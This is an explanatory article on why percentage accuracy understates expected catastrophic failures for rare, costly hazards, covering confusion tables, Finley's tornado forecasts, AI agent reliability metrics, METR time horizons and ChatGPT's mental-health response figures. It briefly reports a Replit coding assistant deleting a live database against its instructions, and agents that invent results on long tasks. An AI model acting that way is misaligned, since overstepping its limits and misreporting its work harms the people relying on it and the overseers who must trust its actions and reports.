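# From percentage accuracy to expected catastrophic failures when the event is rare and costly

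## What does "90 percent accurate" say, and what does it leave out?

Accuracy is the share of test cases in which a model's output was right. A model that is 90 percent accurate was right in 90 of every 100 test cases, so its error rate is 10 percent. Developers and researchers quote accuracy for systems that diagnose disease, forecast storms, sort photographs or carry out office work, and the person who must decide whether a system is safe to use often sees this number first. That person needs to know how many serious failures to expect and how much harm each will do. When the dangerous event is rare and very harmful, two systems with the same accuracy can differ enormously in both, and a system can be safer than a more accurate one.

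### How testers arrive at the figure

Testers measure accuracy by running the model on a test set, a collection of cases for which they have already settled the right answers, and dividing the number of outputs that match by the number of cases. If 900 outputs out of 1,000 match, accuracy is 90 percent. Every error counts equally. Deep learning brought the error rate on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, down from 26 percent to under 3 percent, according to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025). Confusing two breeds of dog added as much to either figure as any other mistake.

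In medicine, the right answers usually come from a slower or more invasive procedure that doctors trust more. For example, researchers check a blood test for prostate cancer against a biopsy. Grunau and Linn (2018), in *Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests*, point out that researchers also choose how many sick and healthy people to include in such a study, based on budget, convenience and the patients available. In a study of 100 sick and 100 healthy people, 50 percent have the disease, which is rarely true of the population of interest.

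Tests of language models have a similar weakness. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is the score on one fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is an estimate of the score on the wider population of similar questions. Benchmark accuracy can also be too high because test questions have leaked into the training data. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, NIST responded in July 2026 with a programme that tests models on data their developers cannot access.

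### Doing a risky task and looking for a rare hazard

Sometimes the model does a risky task itself, such as driving a car, recommending a treatment, or working as an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by taking actions with software tools. Any error may then be a failure, but the error rate counts all errors the same. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) observe in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that a success rate cannot distinguish a harmless formatting mistake from the deletion of files, or an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails just as often at random. The second distinction matters because an operator can keep an agent away from tasks on which it always fails. One of their examples is a Replit coding assistant that deleted a live database although its instructions forbade it.

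*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models and 4 clinical AI tools on questions that physicians had sent to specialists. A panel of doctors rated the possible actions in each case for benefit and harm. If followed without correction, the systems' recommendations could have caused severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6 percent of cases, depending on the system. More than 80 percent of the severe errors were omissions of something the patient needed. Language models had by then reached the ceiling of the traditional tests of medical knowledge, yet their rates of dangerous advice still varied widely. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37 percent of cases, more than following any of the systems.

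At other times, the model screens many harmless cases for a rare hazard, and people act on its alarms. Most of its errors may then cost little, while a few cost a great deal. For example, a hypothetical model screens 100,000 cases a year. One case in 1,000 is hazardous, meaning that a wrong output can lead to serious harm. One in ten missed hazards becomes a catastrophe, a failure whose harm is irreversible and far greater than that of ordinary errors. Each catastrophe costs $100 million, and each false alarm costs $1,000.

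### The four-cell table

Two kinds of case and two kinds of output make four possible results. An alarm on a hazardous case is a hit, and silence on a hazardous case is a miss. An alarm on a harmless case is a false alarm, and silence on a harmless case is a correct negative. Suppose that the screening model gives the right output on 90 percent of the hazardous cases and also on 90 percent of the harmless ones. Its year looks like this:

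| | Hazardous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 hits | 9,990 false alarms | 10,080 |
| No alarm | 10 misses | 89,910 correct negatives | 89,920 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Accuracy is the number of hits plus correct negatives, divided by the total number of cases. Here that is 90,000 out of 100,000, or 90 percent. Several other rates come from the same table.

| Rate | Calculation | In the example |
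|---|---|---|
| Base rate | hazardous cases ÷ all cases | 100 ÷ 100,000 = 0.1% |
| Sensitivity | hits ÷ hazardous cases | 90 ÷ 100 = 90% |
| Miss rate | misses ÷ hazardous cases | 10 ÷ 100 = 10% |
| False alarm rate | false alarms ÷ harmless cases | 9,990 ÷ 99,900 = 10% |
| Precision | hits ÷ all alarms | 90 ÷ 10,080 = 0.9% |

Sensitivity and the miss rate sum to one. Sensitivity and precision are easy to confuse because both have the number of hits as the numerator. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) explain in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that sensitivity is conditional on the true outcome, which nobody knows when the model gives its output, whereas precision is conditional on the output, which the user has. In the example, the model catches nine in ten hazards, but 111 of every 112 alarms are false.

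Different fields use different names for these measures. Sensitivity is also called recall or probability of detection, and precision is also called positive predictive value. *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill* (Stephenson, 2000) uses "hit rate" to mean sensitivity, while *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification* (Ebert and Milne, 2022) lists it among the names for accuracy. Stephenson also warns against confusing the false alarm rate with the false alarm ratio, which is the share of alarms that are false. In the example, the false alarm rate is 10 percent and the false alarm ratio is 99 percent.

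### Why a rare hazard hardly affects accuracy

Of any N cases, base rate × N are hazardous, and the model is right on a share of them equal to its sensitivity. The remaining (1 − base rate) × N are harmless, and there the model is right on a share equal to one minus its false alarm rate. Adding the right outputs and dividing by N gives

accuracy = base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × (1 − false alarm rate)

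Grunau and Linn derive the same equation for medical tests and call one minus the false alarm rate "specificity." Accuracy is therefore a weighted average of performance on hazardous and harmless cases, and the base rate sets the weights. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the hazardous cases have a weight of 0.001. If a model went from catching every hazard to catching none and its false alarm rate stayed the same, its accuracy would fall by a tenth of a percentage point.

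Here are four possible models for the same 100,000 cases:

| Model | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct negatives | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches every hazard | 100 | 0 | 10,000 | 89,900 | 90.0% |
| Catches nine in ten | 90 | 10 | 9,990 | 89,910 | 90.0% |
| Catches none | 0 | 100 | 9,900 | 90,000 | 90.0% |
| Never raises an alarm | 0 | 100 | 0 | 99,900 | 99.9% |

A model with 90 percent accuracy makes 10,000 errors here. At most 100 of them can be misses, because there are only 100 hazards. The false alarm rate must therefore be between 9.9 and 10.0 percent, but the sensitivity could be anywhere from zero to 100 percent. The model that never raises an alarm is useless, yet it has the highest accuracy in the table. When an event is rare, a rule that never predicts it can be more accurate than a model that detects it, which is known as the accuracy paradox.

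The weights are also why the same test can have different accuracies in different groups of patients. Grunau and Linn rework a textbook example, an exercise test for coronary heart disease with a sensitivity of about 60 percent and a false alarm rate of about 9 percent. In the original study, 65 percent of the patients were ill, and the test was 71 percent accurate. Among 1,000 patients of whom only 5 percent are ill, the same test gives 894 right answers, which makes it nearly 90 percent accurate, but it misses 20 of the 50 patients who have the disease.

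A model with low accuracy can still have a low miss rate. Van Calster and colleagues examine ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, on 894 patients, 434 of whom had cancer. When an estimated probability of 10 percent or more counted as an alarm, the model produced 414 hits, 20 misses, 164 false alarms and 296 correct negatives. Its accuracy was 79 percent, but its sensitivity was 95 percent. Most of the errors were false alarms. Doctors who choose such a low threshold accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer cancers.

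### Finley's tornado forecasts

The accuracy paradox has been familiar to weather forecasters since the 1880s. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, reconstructs how it came up. In the spring of 1884 Sergeant John Park Finley of the US Army Signal Corps ran an experimental programme of tornado forecasts for 18 districts in the central and eastern United States. Twice a day he used the latest weather maps to declare conditions in each district favourable or unfavourable for tornadoes. He counted a favourable forecast as right if a funnel cloud clearly passed within the district during the hours in question, and an unfavourable one as right if none appeared. The results for March to May were:

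| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast "tornado" | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Forecast "no tornado" | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right 2,708 times out of 2,803, an accuracy of 96.6 percent. He published the results in July. In August, a correspondent of the journal *Science*, quoted by Ebert and Milne, remarked that "an ignoramus in tornado studies" could reach 95 percent by predicting no tornadoes for a whole season. In September, G. K. Gilbert calculated from Finley's data that always predicting "no tornado" would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2 percent.

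In the formula, Finley's 28 hits contributed only about one percentage point of his 96.6 percent score, because the base rate was 1.8 percent. His 2,680 correct negatives contributed the rest. He missed 45 percent of the tornadoes. CAWCR's *Finley Tornados*, an Australian teaching page on forecast scores, shows that his false alarm rate, the share of cases without a tornado in which he forecast one, was only 2.6 percent, but 72 percent of his tornado forecasts were false alarms.

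Finley was nonetheless a better forecaster than someone who always answers "no tornado." One hundred tornado forecasts made at random would have produced about two hits. Finley had 28, which Ebert and Milne put at a little over 15 times what chance would give. Always answering "no tornado" misses all 51 tornadoes, while Finley missed 23, so the more accurate rule in this comparison is also the more dangerous one. In Stephenson's variant, Finley tosses a coin whenever he is about to forecast a tornado and keeps the forecast only if the coin lands heads. Hits fall from 28 to 14 and misses rise from 23 to 37, yet accuracy rises to 97.4 percent.

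The record of tornadoes that Finley checked his forecasts against was doubtful. He admitted that his 800 or so reporting stations were too few for the territory, so some of the 72 false alarms may have been tornadoes that nobody reported. Stephenson thinks unreported tornadoes are the most likely reason Finley forecast about twice as many tornadoes as observers recorded. But forecasters of severe events also have good reason to warn too often, because missing a tornado is usually far worse than giving a false alarm.

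Finley's critics disagreed about what he had done wrong. Gilbert blamed the assumption that forecasting a tornado and forecasting none are equally difficult. M. H. Doolittle, a mathematician who returned to the matter in 1888, objected to the averaging itself. According to Murphy, Doolittle held that pooling the percentages for such different classes of prediction produces nothing of value, and that correcting the pooled figure for chance only makes its worthlessness less obvious. Doolittle's objection is more useful for a safety decision, because a correction for chance still produces a single number, and nobody can work out the count of misses from that number alone.

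### What is missing from an accuracy figure

Even a separate count of misses would not be enough. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, hold that a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and documented evidence, whereas average benchmark accuracy measures only capability. Someone who has only the accuracy figure lacks four pieces of information:

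- The type of error, since misses and false alarms, or omissions and wrong advice, all go into one error rate.
- Exposure, the amount of use a system gets in cases, hours, miles or tasks, which Pan and colleagues say operators of AI systems rarely record, so that a count of incidents cannot become a rate.
- Severity, the harm that one failure does, since a $1,000 false alarm and a miss that ends in a $100 million catastrophe each count as one error.
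- The conditions of use, which can undo a good result: the National Academies describe racing drones that beat the Swiss champion by half a second, then lost easily to human champions once the track was slightly different.

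## How many failures does 90 percent accuracy imply?

If a model does a task and every error is a failure, 90 percent accuracy means an average of 10 failures per 100 tasks. If the model screens for a rare hazard, most of its errors do little harm, and the number of catastrophes depends on how common the hazard is, how often the model misses it and how often a miss leads to catastrophe. Two models with 90 percent accuracy can then differ in expected loss by a factor of about 100.

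### When every error is a failure

The expected number of failures is the number of tasks multiplied by the error rate, so 100 tasks at an error rate of 10 percent give 10. "Expected" means the average over many batches of 100 tasks, and the count in any one batch varies by chance. If failures are independent, meaning that one failure does not change the chance of another, the count has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 3, and about 95 percent of batches contain between 5 and 16 failures. A user who counts 6 failures in the first 100 tasks therefore has little reason to think the model is more than 90 percent accurate. In a batch of 10,000 tasks, the expected number is 1,000 and the 95 percent range is about 940 to 1,060, which is much narrower in proportion to the expected number.

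People often review a model's work before it takes effect, and many errors are trivial, so the calculation also needs factors for review and severity. For example, suppose an agent performs 10,000 tasks with an error rate of 10 percent, a reviewer catches 80 percent of the errors, and 5 percent of both caught and missed errors are serious. The agent makes 1,000 errors, the reviewer misses 200, and 10 of those do serious harm. Without the reviewer, 50 errors would do serious harm. This is why Rabanser and colleagues think an agent with a 90 percent success rate and unpredictable failures may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system.

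Some tests measure the rate of serious errors directly. The rates that Wu and colleagues found for medical advice imply between 29 and 246 recommendations that could cause severe harm per 1,000 similar cases, depending on the system. The number of patients harmed then depends on how many doctors follow the advice.

### The formula for a rare hazard

When a model screens many cases for a rare hazard, the expected number of catastrophes is

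catastrophes = cases × base rate × miss rate × chance that a miss becomes a catastrophe

Take the screening model from the running example, with a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity (one minus the false alarm rate) of 90 percent as well:

1. The model screens 100,000 cases a year, and 1 in 1,000 is hazardous, which makes 100 hazardous cases.
2. It misses 10 percent of them, or 10 cases.
3. One miss in ten becomes a catastrophe, so the operator should expect 1 catastrophe a year.

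The same model raises 9,990 false alarms a year, and its precision is 0.9 percent.

The expected loss is the average yearly loss over many repetitions of the same year. To find it, multiply the expected number of each costly outcome by its cost and add the results:

1 × $100 million + 9,990 × $1,000 = $109.99 million

The operator should therefore budget for a loss of about $110 million a year, 91 percent of it from the one expected catastrophe. This figure excludes the cost of dealing with the 90 hazards the model catches, which a real operator would have to add.

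Each missed hazard has a one-in-ten chance of costing $100 million, so it costs $10 million on average, as much as 10,000 false alarms.

Because the factors multiply, a mistake in any of them carries straight through to the result. The base rate is often the least certain. If the model keeps the same sensitivity and specificity while hazards become rarer or more common, its accuracy stays at 90 percent, but the losses change greatly:

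| Base rate | Hazardous cases | Misses | Expected catastrophes | False alarms | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 9,999 | $20 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 1 | 9,990 | $110 million |
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 9,900 | $1,010 million |

Engineers have long defined risk as probability multiplied by severity. Rabanser and colleagues take this definition from a 1981 paper by Kaplan and Garrick and use it to score AI agents. They multiply the share of tasks in which an agent breaks a safety rule by the average severity of the violations, and subtract the product from one. A mild violation has a severity of 0.25 and a severe one 1.0, so a severe violation counts only four times as much as a mild one. In the running example, a catastrophe costs 100,000 times as much as a false alarm. Because the severity scale is so compressed, the score can be used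 to rank agents but not to calculate an expected loss.

### Different losses at the same accuracy

At 90 percent accuracy the screening model makes 10,000 errors a year, and anything from 0 to 100 of them can be misses. If M of them are misses, the remaining 10,000 − M are false alarms, and

expected loss = M × $10 million + (10,000 − M) × $1,000

The first three models in this table all have 90 percent accuracy, and the last two follow a fixed rule:

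| Model | Accuracy | Misses | False alarms | Expected catastrophes | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches every hazard | 90.0% | 0 | 10,000 | 0 | $10 million |
| Catches nine in ten | 90.0% | 10 | 9,990 | 1 | $110 million |
| Catches none | 90.0% | 100 | 9,900 | 10 | $1,010 million |
| Always answers "safe" | 99.9% | 100 | 0 | 10 | $1,000 million |
| Always answers "hazard" | 0.1% | 0 | 99,900 | 0 | $100 million |

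Suppose an operator replaced the model that catches nine hazards in ten with one that always answers "safe". Accuracy would rise from 90 to 99.9 percent, but the expected loss would also rise, from $110 million to $1 billion.

The last row shows the result of treating every case as a hazard. This is right only once in 1,000 cases, yet it costs about $10 million a year less than using the model with 90 percent sensitivity and specificity. At these prices, the operator would do better to check every case by hand at $1,000 each than to use the model. This result assumes that a false alarm still costs $1,000 when there are 99,900 of them. If staff began to ignore the alarms, they would miss some hazards and the loss would be higher.

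### The chance of at least one catastrophe

An expected number of 1 catastrophe a year does not mean that one happens every year. Some years have none and others have several. If p is the chance that a single case ends in catastrophe and the cases are independent, the chance that one case passes without a catastrophe is 1 − p. The chance that all n cases do so is (1 − p)^n, and therefore

chance of at least one catastrophe = 1 − (1 − p)^n

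In the running example, p is 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 100,000, and n is 100,000. The chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is about 63 percent. About 37 percent of years have no catastrophe, 37 percent have exactly one, and 26 percent have two or more. The operator loses about $10 million in a year with no catastrophe, $110 million in a year with one, and at least $210 million in a year with two or more. The actual loss matches the expected loss of $110 million in only about one year in three.

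For very rare events, the expected number and the chance of at least one are almost equal. An expected 0.01 catastrophes a year means a 1 percent chance of at least one, and an expected 0.1 means a 9.5 percent chance. The two differ more as the expected number grows, because a chance cannot exceed 100 percent. The model that always answers "safe" has an expected 10 catastrophes a year and a 99.995 percent chance of at least one. The model that catches nine in ten has an expected 1 and a 63 percent chance. Judged only by these chances, the first model seems less than twice as bad, although its expected number of catastrophes is ten times as high.

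The expected number of catastrophes is therefore the right quantity for setting a budget or comparing two models. The chance of at least one matters more when a single catastrophe would be intolerable, for example because it would bankrupt the operator. That chance grows with use. At 1 in 100,000 per case, at least one catastrophe becomes more likely than not after about 69,000 cases, which the screening model reaches in a little over eight months. A pilot of 1,000 cases would have a 99 percent chance of ending without a catastrophe.

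### Tasks with many steps

The same arithmetic applies to a single long task. An AI agent that repairs a program may open files, run searches, edit code and run tests, and one wrong step can spoil the result. If every step must succeed and the steps are independent, the task's chance of success is the success rate per step raised to the number of steps. An agent that is 99 percent reliable at each step has a 0.99^100, or about 37 percent, chance of completing a 100-step task.

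| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | almost 0 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An agent that completes 90 percent of its 100-step tasks can fail at no more than about 1 step in 950. "90 percent accurate" can therefore describe very different systems, depending on whether the tester scored steps or whole tasks.

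The calculation is pessimistic in one respect, because agents can notice a failed step and try again. Rabanser and colleagues deliberately made some of their agents' software tools fail or return errors, and most of the models they tested coped well. The same models were often more sensitive to harmless rewording of the instructions. An agent can recover much more easily from an error message than from a misunderstanding it never detects.

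In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) measured how much performance falls as tasks get longer. They collected 23,392 runs from 10 open-weight models on 396 tasks, which would take a person anywhere from less than five minutes to two hours or more. They scored each run by the share of the task's parts that the agent completed, weighted by importance. In software engineering, the average score fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest. In document processing, it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. A fixed failure rate per step would have produced a clear decline in both, so the number of steps alone is not enough to predict an agent's success on long tasks.

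Khanal and colleagues also found runs in which an agent stopped making coherent progress and began to repeat actions, contradict itself or invent results. The strongest models did this most often, in up to 19 percent of runs, which the researchers attribute to those models' more ambitious plans. An agent that starts failing this way tends to continue, so errors in successive steps are not independent.

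### Success on every one of several runs

A language model can succeed at a task once and fail at the same task an hour later, so someone who relies on an agent every day needs to know how consistently it succeeds. All-of-k success is the probability that an agent succeeds on all of k repeated runs of a task, averaged over the tasks in a test. *τ-bench* (2024), which tests agents on customer service requests, introduced this measure as pass^k. The older pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds. Pass@k suits a programmer who can generate several solutions and keep the one that passes the checks, but it is a poor fit for customer service, where a second attempt doesn't help a customer whose booking the agent has already cancelled by mistake.

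To estimate all-of-k success, testers run each task n times and count the successes, c. They then calculate the share of groups of k runs that contain only successes. This share is C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Suppose an agent succeeds on 4 of 5 runs of one task. There are 10 ways to choose 3 of the 5 runs, and 4 of them exclude the failed run, so the estimate of all-of-three success is 40 percent. The estimate for at least one success in three is 100 percent, because only one run failed and every group of 3 therefore contains a success.

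If the runs are independent and the agent has the same success rate, p, on every task, its all-of-k success rate is p^k. An agent with a 90 percent success rate would succeed in all eight runs 43 percent of the time. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) reports that results often depart from this formula. In the τ-bench figures that Khanal and colleagues cite, OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded on 61 percent of retail tasks in a single run and on 25 percent in all eight runs, whereas the formula gives 2 percent for eight runs. The likely reason is that tasks differ in difficulty. An agent that always succeeds on some tasks and always fails on the others gets the same score for eight runs as for one. An agent with an average success rate of 90 percent can therefore have an all-of-eight score anywhere between 43 and 90 percent.

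The gap between occasional and consistent success persists in models from 2026. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a test of coding agents, reports that scores drop by a factor of two to three when agents must succeed on all three runs rather than at least one. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-stage analytical tasks, GLM-5.3-Flash got every decision right in at least one of three attempts on 54 percent of one group of 48 tasks, and in all three attempts on 31 percent. In another group of 18 tasks, 11 of the 13 agents got no task right all three times.

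More capable models have not reliably been more consistent. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released over about two years, five times on each task, with deliberate randomness switched off where the providers allowed it. Even the newest models were only modestly consistent in their outcomes. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to solve a problem and does not always use the same one.

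### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes a widely cited measure of what agents can do, called the 50 percent time horizon. This is the task length at which METR predicts an agent will succeed half the time, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that researchers give an agent tasks of many lengths, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They fit a curve of success rate against task length and find where it crosses 50 percent.

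In May 2026 METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its existing tasks. In November it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds much longer tasks and finds that some abilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If a model with a 16-hour horizon attempted 100 comparable tasks, each about 16 hours of work for a skilled person, METR would expect it to fail at about 50 of them. The 16 hours is the time a person would need, not the time the model works alone, because agents are usually much faster than people on tasks they complete.

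The horizon shrinks quickly when a user needs a higher success rate. For GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, METR found a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes at 50 percent success. At 80 percent it was only 25 minutes, as tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a discussion thread, reported at the time. If the curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of task length, the horizon at any success rate q is

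horizon at q = 50 percent horizon × ((1 − q) ÷ q)^s

where s is larger when success falls more slowly with task length. The two GPT-5 figures give an s of about 1.23. Extending the curve gives a horizon of about 9 minutes at 90 percent success and half a minute at 99 percent.

Those last two numbers show how steep the fall could be, but they are not measurements. In a note on the method's limits, METR (2026) estimates that measuring a 99 percent horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task length, and that far fewer than 1 percent of the tasks could be allowed to be faulty. If 2 percent were impossible because of a mistake in the test, no model could score above 98 percent, and every model's 99 percent horizon would come out as zero. METR also says that some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98 percent or more, because reliability is critical and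 the results are hard to check.

Even the 80 percent figures are disputed. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis of the data, argues that the 80 percent horizons are about ten times too long because METR's model ignores how much tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, for example, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The 50 percent horizon has wide error bars too. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's at 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1 hour and 49 minutes to more than 20 hours.

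A horizon also applies only to the kind of task that METR tested. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which an agent operates a computer by looking at the screen. Newsroom America reports that the November update also included tasks that call for judgment, such as designing new tests for AI models. METR's staff found none of the resulting designs useful, although the newest models came closer to the required standard than models from a year earlier.

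Comparisons with everyday work support the same conclusion. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data from OpenAI and Google on tasks their employees gave to AI. At 80 percent success, horizon estimates based on METR's results were 33 times longer than the actual horizon at OpenAI and 41 times longer than at Google. The exact ratios are uncertain because Naam extrapolated the benchmark estimates from a broader index of AI ability, and some of the employees' tasks may have been impossible. The ratios are still large enough that nobody should use a benchmark horizon in a failure calculation for a particular workplace without testing the agent there.

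### A real deployment: ChatGPT and mental health emergencies

In October 2025, OpenAI published most of the numbers an outsider would need to start such a calculation for ChatGPT. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* estimates the share of weekly users who show signs of three kinds of distress and gives GPT-5's scores on difficult test conversations, where a response passes if it complies with the company's guidelines. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Updates ChatGPT to Better Respond to Mental Health Crises*.

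| Sign of distress | Share of weekly users | Number of people | Compliance on difficult tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 92% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 91% |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 97% |

OpenAI's figures do not show that 108,000 people a week receive an inadequate response in conversations about suicidal planning or intent. That number comes from multiplying 1.2 million people by the 9 percent of test responses that did not comply, which leaves out several factors.

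OpenAI chose the test conversations because they were likely to produce bad responses, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. The rate in real conversations is probably lower than 9 percent. OpenAI estimates that its update cut the rate of non-compliant responses in actual use by 65 percent in this area, but it does not give the rate before or after the update. The rate could have fallen from 20 percent to 7 percent, or from 2 percent to 0.7 percent.

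The 0.15 percent is a share of users, while the 9 percent is a share of test conversations. Someone in a crisis may have many conversations in a week, and each one is another chance of a bad response, which would raise the number of people affected. OpenAI also estimates that 0.05 percent of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, but that share can't be converted into a count without the total number of messages.

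The number of catastrophic failures also depends on how likely a bad response is to lead to serious harm. A response can break the guidelines without hurting anyone, for example by leaving out a helpline number that the user already has. If 1 in 10,000 of those 108,000 responses contributed to serious harm, there would be about 11 cases a week. If 1 in a million did, there would be about one every nine weeks. OpenAI gives no estimate of this chance, and any estimate would have to consider what would have happened to the same people without ChatGPT.

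OpenAI's counts are uncertain because it has to detect these conversations automatically, and rare events are hard to count. A detector that wrongly flagged 1 user in 1,000, or 0.1 percent, would produce more false alarms than the 0.07 percent of users the company reports for psychosis and mania. The grading is also uncertain. Clinicians who judged the model's responses agreed with each other only 71 to 77 percent of the time, so reasonable experts could put the share of bad responses well above or below 9 percent.

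The calculation applies only to the autumn of 2025, and OpenAI cautioned that its estimates might change materially as its methods and users changed. In a later post, OpenAI described work on recognising risk that becomes clear only over time, because signs of danger can be subtle and spread over many messages. If so, a rate per message is the wrong basis for the calculation, since every response can look acceptable while the conversation goes badly. A usable estimate would require knowing what share of high-risk conversations in ordinary traffic ChatGPT handled badly, and some follow-up of the people in them.

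## When does multiplying a rate by a volume give the wrong number?

Multiplying the number of cases by several average rates gives an estimate of the expected number of catastrophes. This estimate is too low if the model mostly misses the most dangerous hazards, if real use is harder than the test, or if a second check fails on the same cases as the first. When failures cluster, the expected number is still correct, but the worst years are much worse than if failures were independent.

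### Misses among the most dangerous cases

A 10 percent miss rate is an average over all hazardous cases, and a model may miss some kinds of hazard far more often than others. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner et al., 2019) examined a model that detects hip fractures on X-rays. It detected 98.1 percent of all 643 fractures but only 90 percent of the 38 subtle ones, which made up 6 percent of the fractures and about a third of the misses. Hidden stratification means that a category such as "fracture" contains unlabelled subgroups, and the model performs much worse on some of them than its average suggests.

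They found a more dangerous case in a model that looks for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, on chest X-rays. Doctors treat the condition with a chest drain, a tube that is visible on the image, and 80 percent of the pneumothoraces in the test set already had one. The researchers measured the chance that the model gives a random patient with the condition a higher score than a random patient without it, which would be 0.5 for guessing. The result was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for pneumothorax patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without one. The model had apparently learned to use the drain as a cue. An untreated pneumothorax can kill, while a treated one is usually harmless, so the model did worst on the patients who most needed a diagnosis.

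A similar subgroup would change the running example a great deal. Suppose 20 of the 100 hazardous cases belong to it, and that only these 20 can lead to a catastrophe:

| Hazardous cases | Number | Misses | Chance that a miss becomes a catastrophe | Expected catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous subgroup | 20 | 8 | 50% | 4 |
| All others | 80 | 2 | 0% | 0 |
| All hazardous cases | 100 | 10 | 10% on average | 4 |

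The averages are the same as before, a 10 percent miss rate and a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, and multiplying them still gives 1 catastrophe a year. But the expected number is 4, and the expected loss is $410 million rather than $110 million. The average of a product is the product of the averages plus their covariance, which is positive when the model tends to miss the more dangerous cases. Here the product of the averages is 0.01 per hazardous case and the covariance is 0.03.

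The formula gives the right answer if the operator took the "one in ten" from hazards that this model missed. It gives the wrong answer if the figure describes hazards in general, for example because it comes from records that predate the model.

If the model missed all 20 dangerous cases, its accuracy would hardly change, but the expected number of catastrophes would rise from 4 to 10.

Models may do worst on the most dangerous cases. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues point out that serious diseases are usually less common than mild ones, so a model has fewer examples to learn from. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes the same mechanism in language models, where a fact that seldom appears in the training data has little influence on what the model learns. It cites a study in which open-source models failed to identify about 60 percent of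 rare diseases, even with the relevant symptoms in the prompt.

### Finding the worst-served group

One remedy is to report worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy in the group where the model is least accurate, or the miss rate in that group. Some training methods also minimise the error in the worst-served group. Both approaches require knowing which group each case belongs to. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that the groups on which medical models fail often do not match the information developers have about their images. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) adds that splitting results by recorded categories cannot reveal failures caused by properties of the image itself, such as small differences in how a machine produced it.

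Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried several ways of finding hidden groups. A specialist can list the important subgroups in advance and label the test cases, but this fails if the list omits the one that matters. A specialist can also look for patterns in the model's errors, which is how a radiologist noticed that many of the missed pneumothoraces had no drain. Finally, software can cluster cases by the model's internal representation of them, and testers can compare the clusters' error rates. This worked well on the chest X-rays, where 84 percent of the images in the low-error cluster showed a drain, against 17 percent in the high-error cluster. On limb X-rays, the clusters barely differed in the subgroups the researchers were looking for.

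Small groups also give imprecise results. If a model misses 8 of 20 cases, the 95 percent confidence interval for its true miss rate runs from 19 to 64 percent. The worst of many groups can look bad by chance alone. If 20 groups each have 20 hazardous cases and a true miss rate of 10 percent, the chance that at least one group shows a miss rate of 25 percent or more is 59 percent. A tester who finds an alarming group should therefore collect new cases from it before drawing conclusions.

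### Tests that differ from real use

Even with the correct miss rate for every group, an estimate based on the old mix of cases can be wrong if the mix changes. The model in the table misses 40 percent of the dangerous subgroup and 2.5 percent of the other hazards. If the subgroup grew from 20 to 50 of the 100 hazardous cases, the same model's misses would rise from 10 to about 21 and expected catastrophes from 4 to 10.

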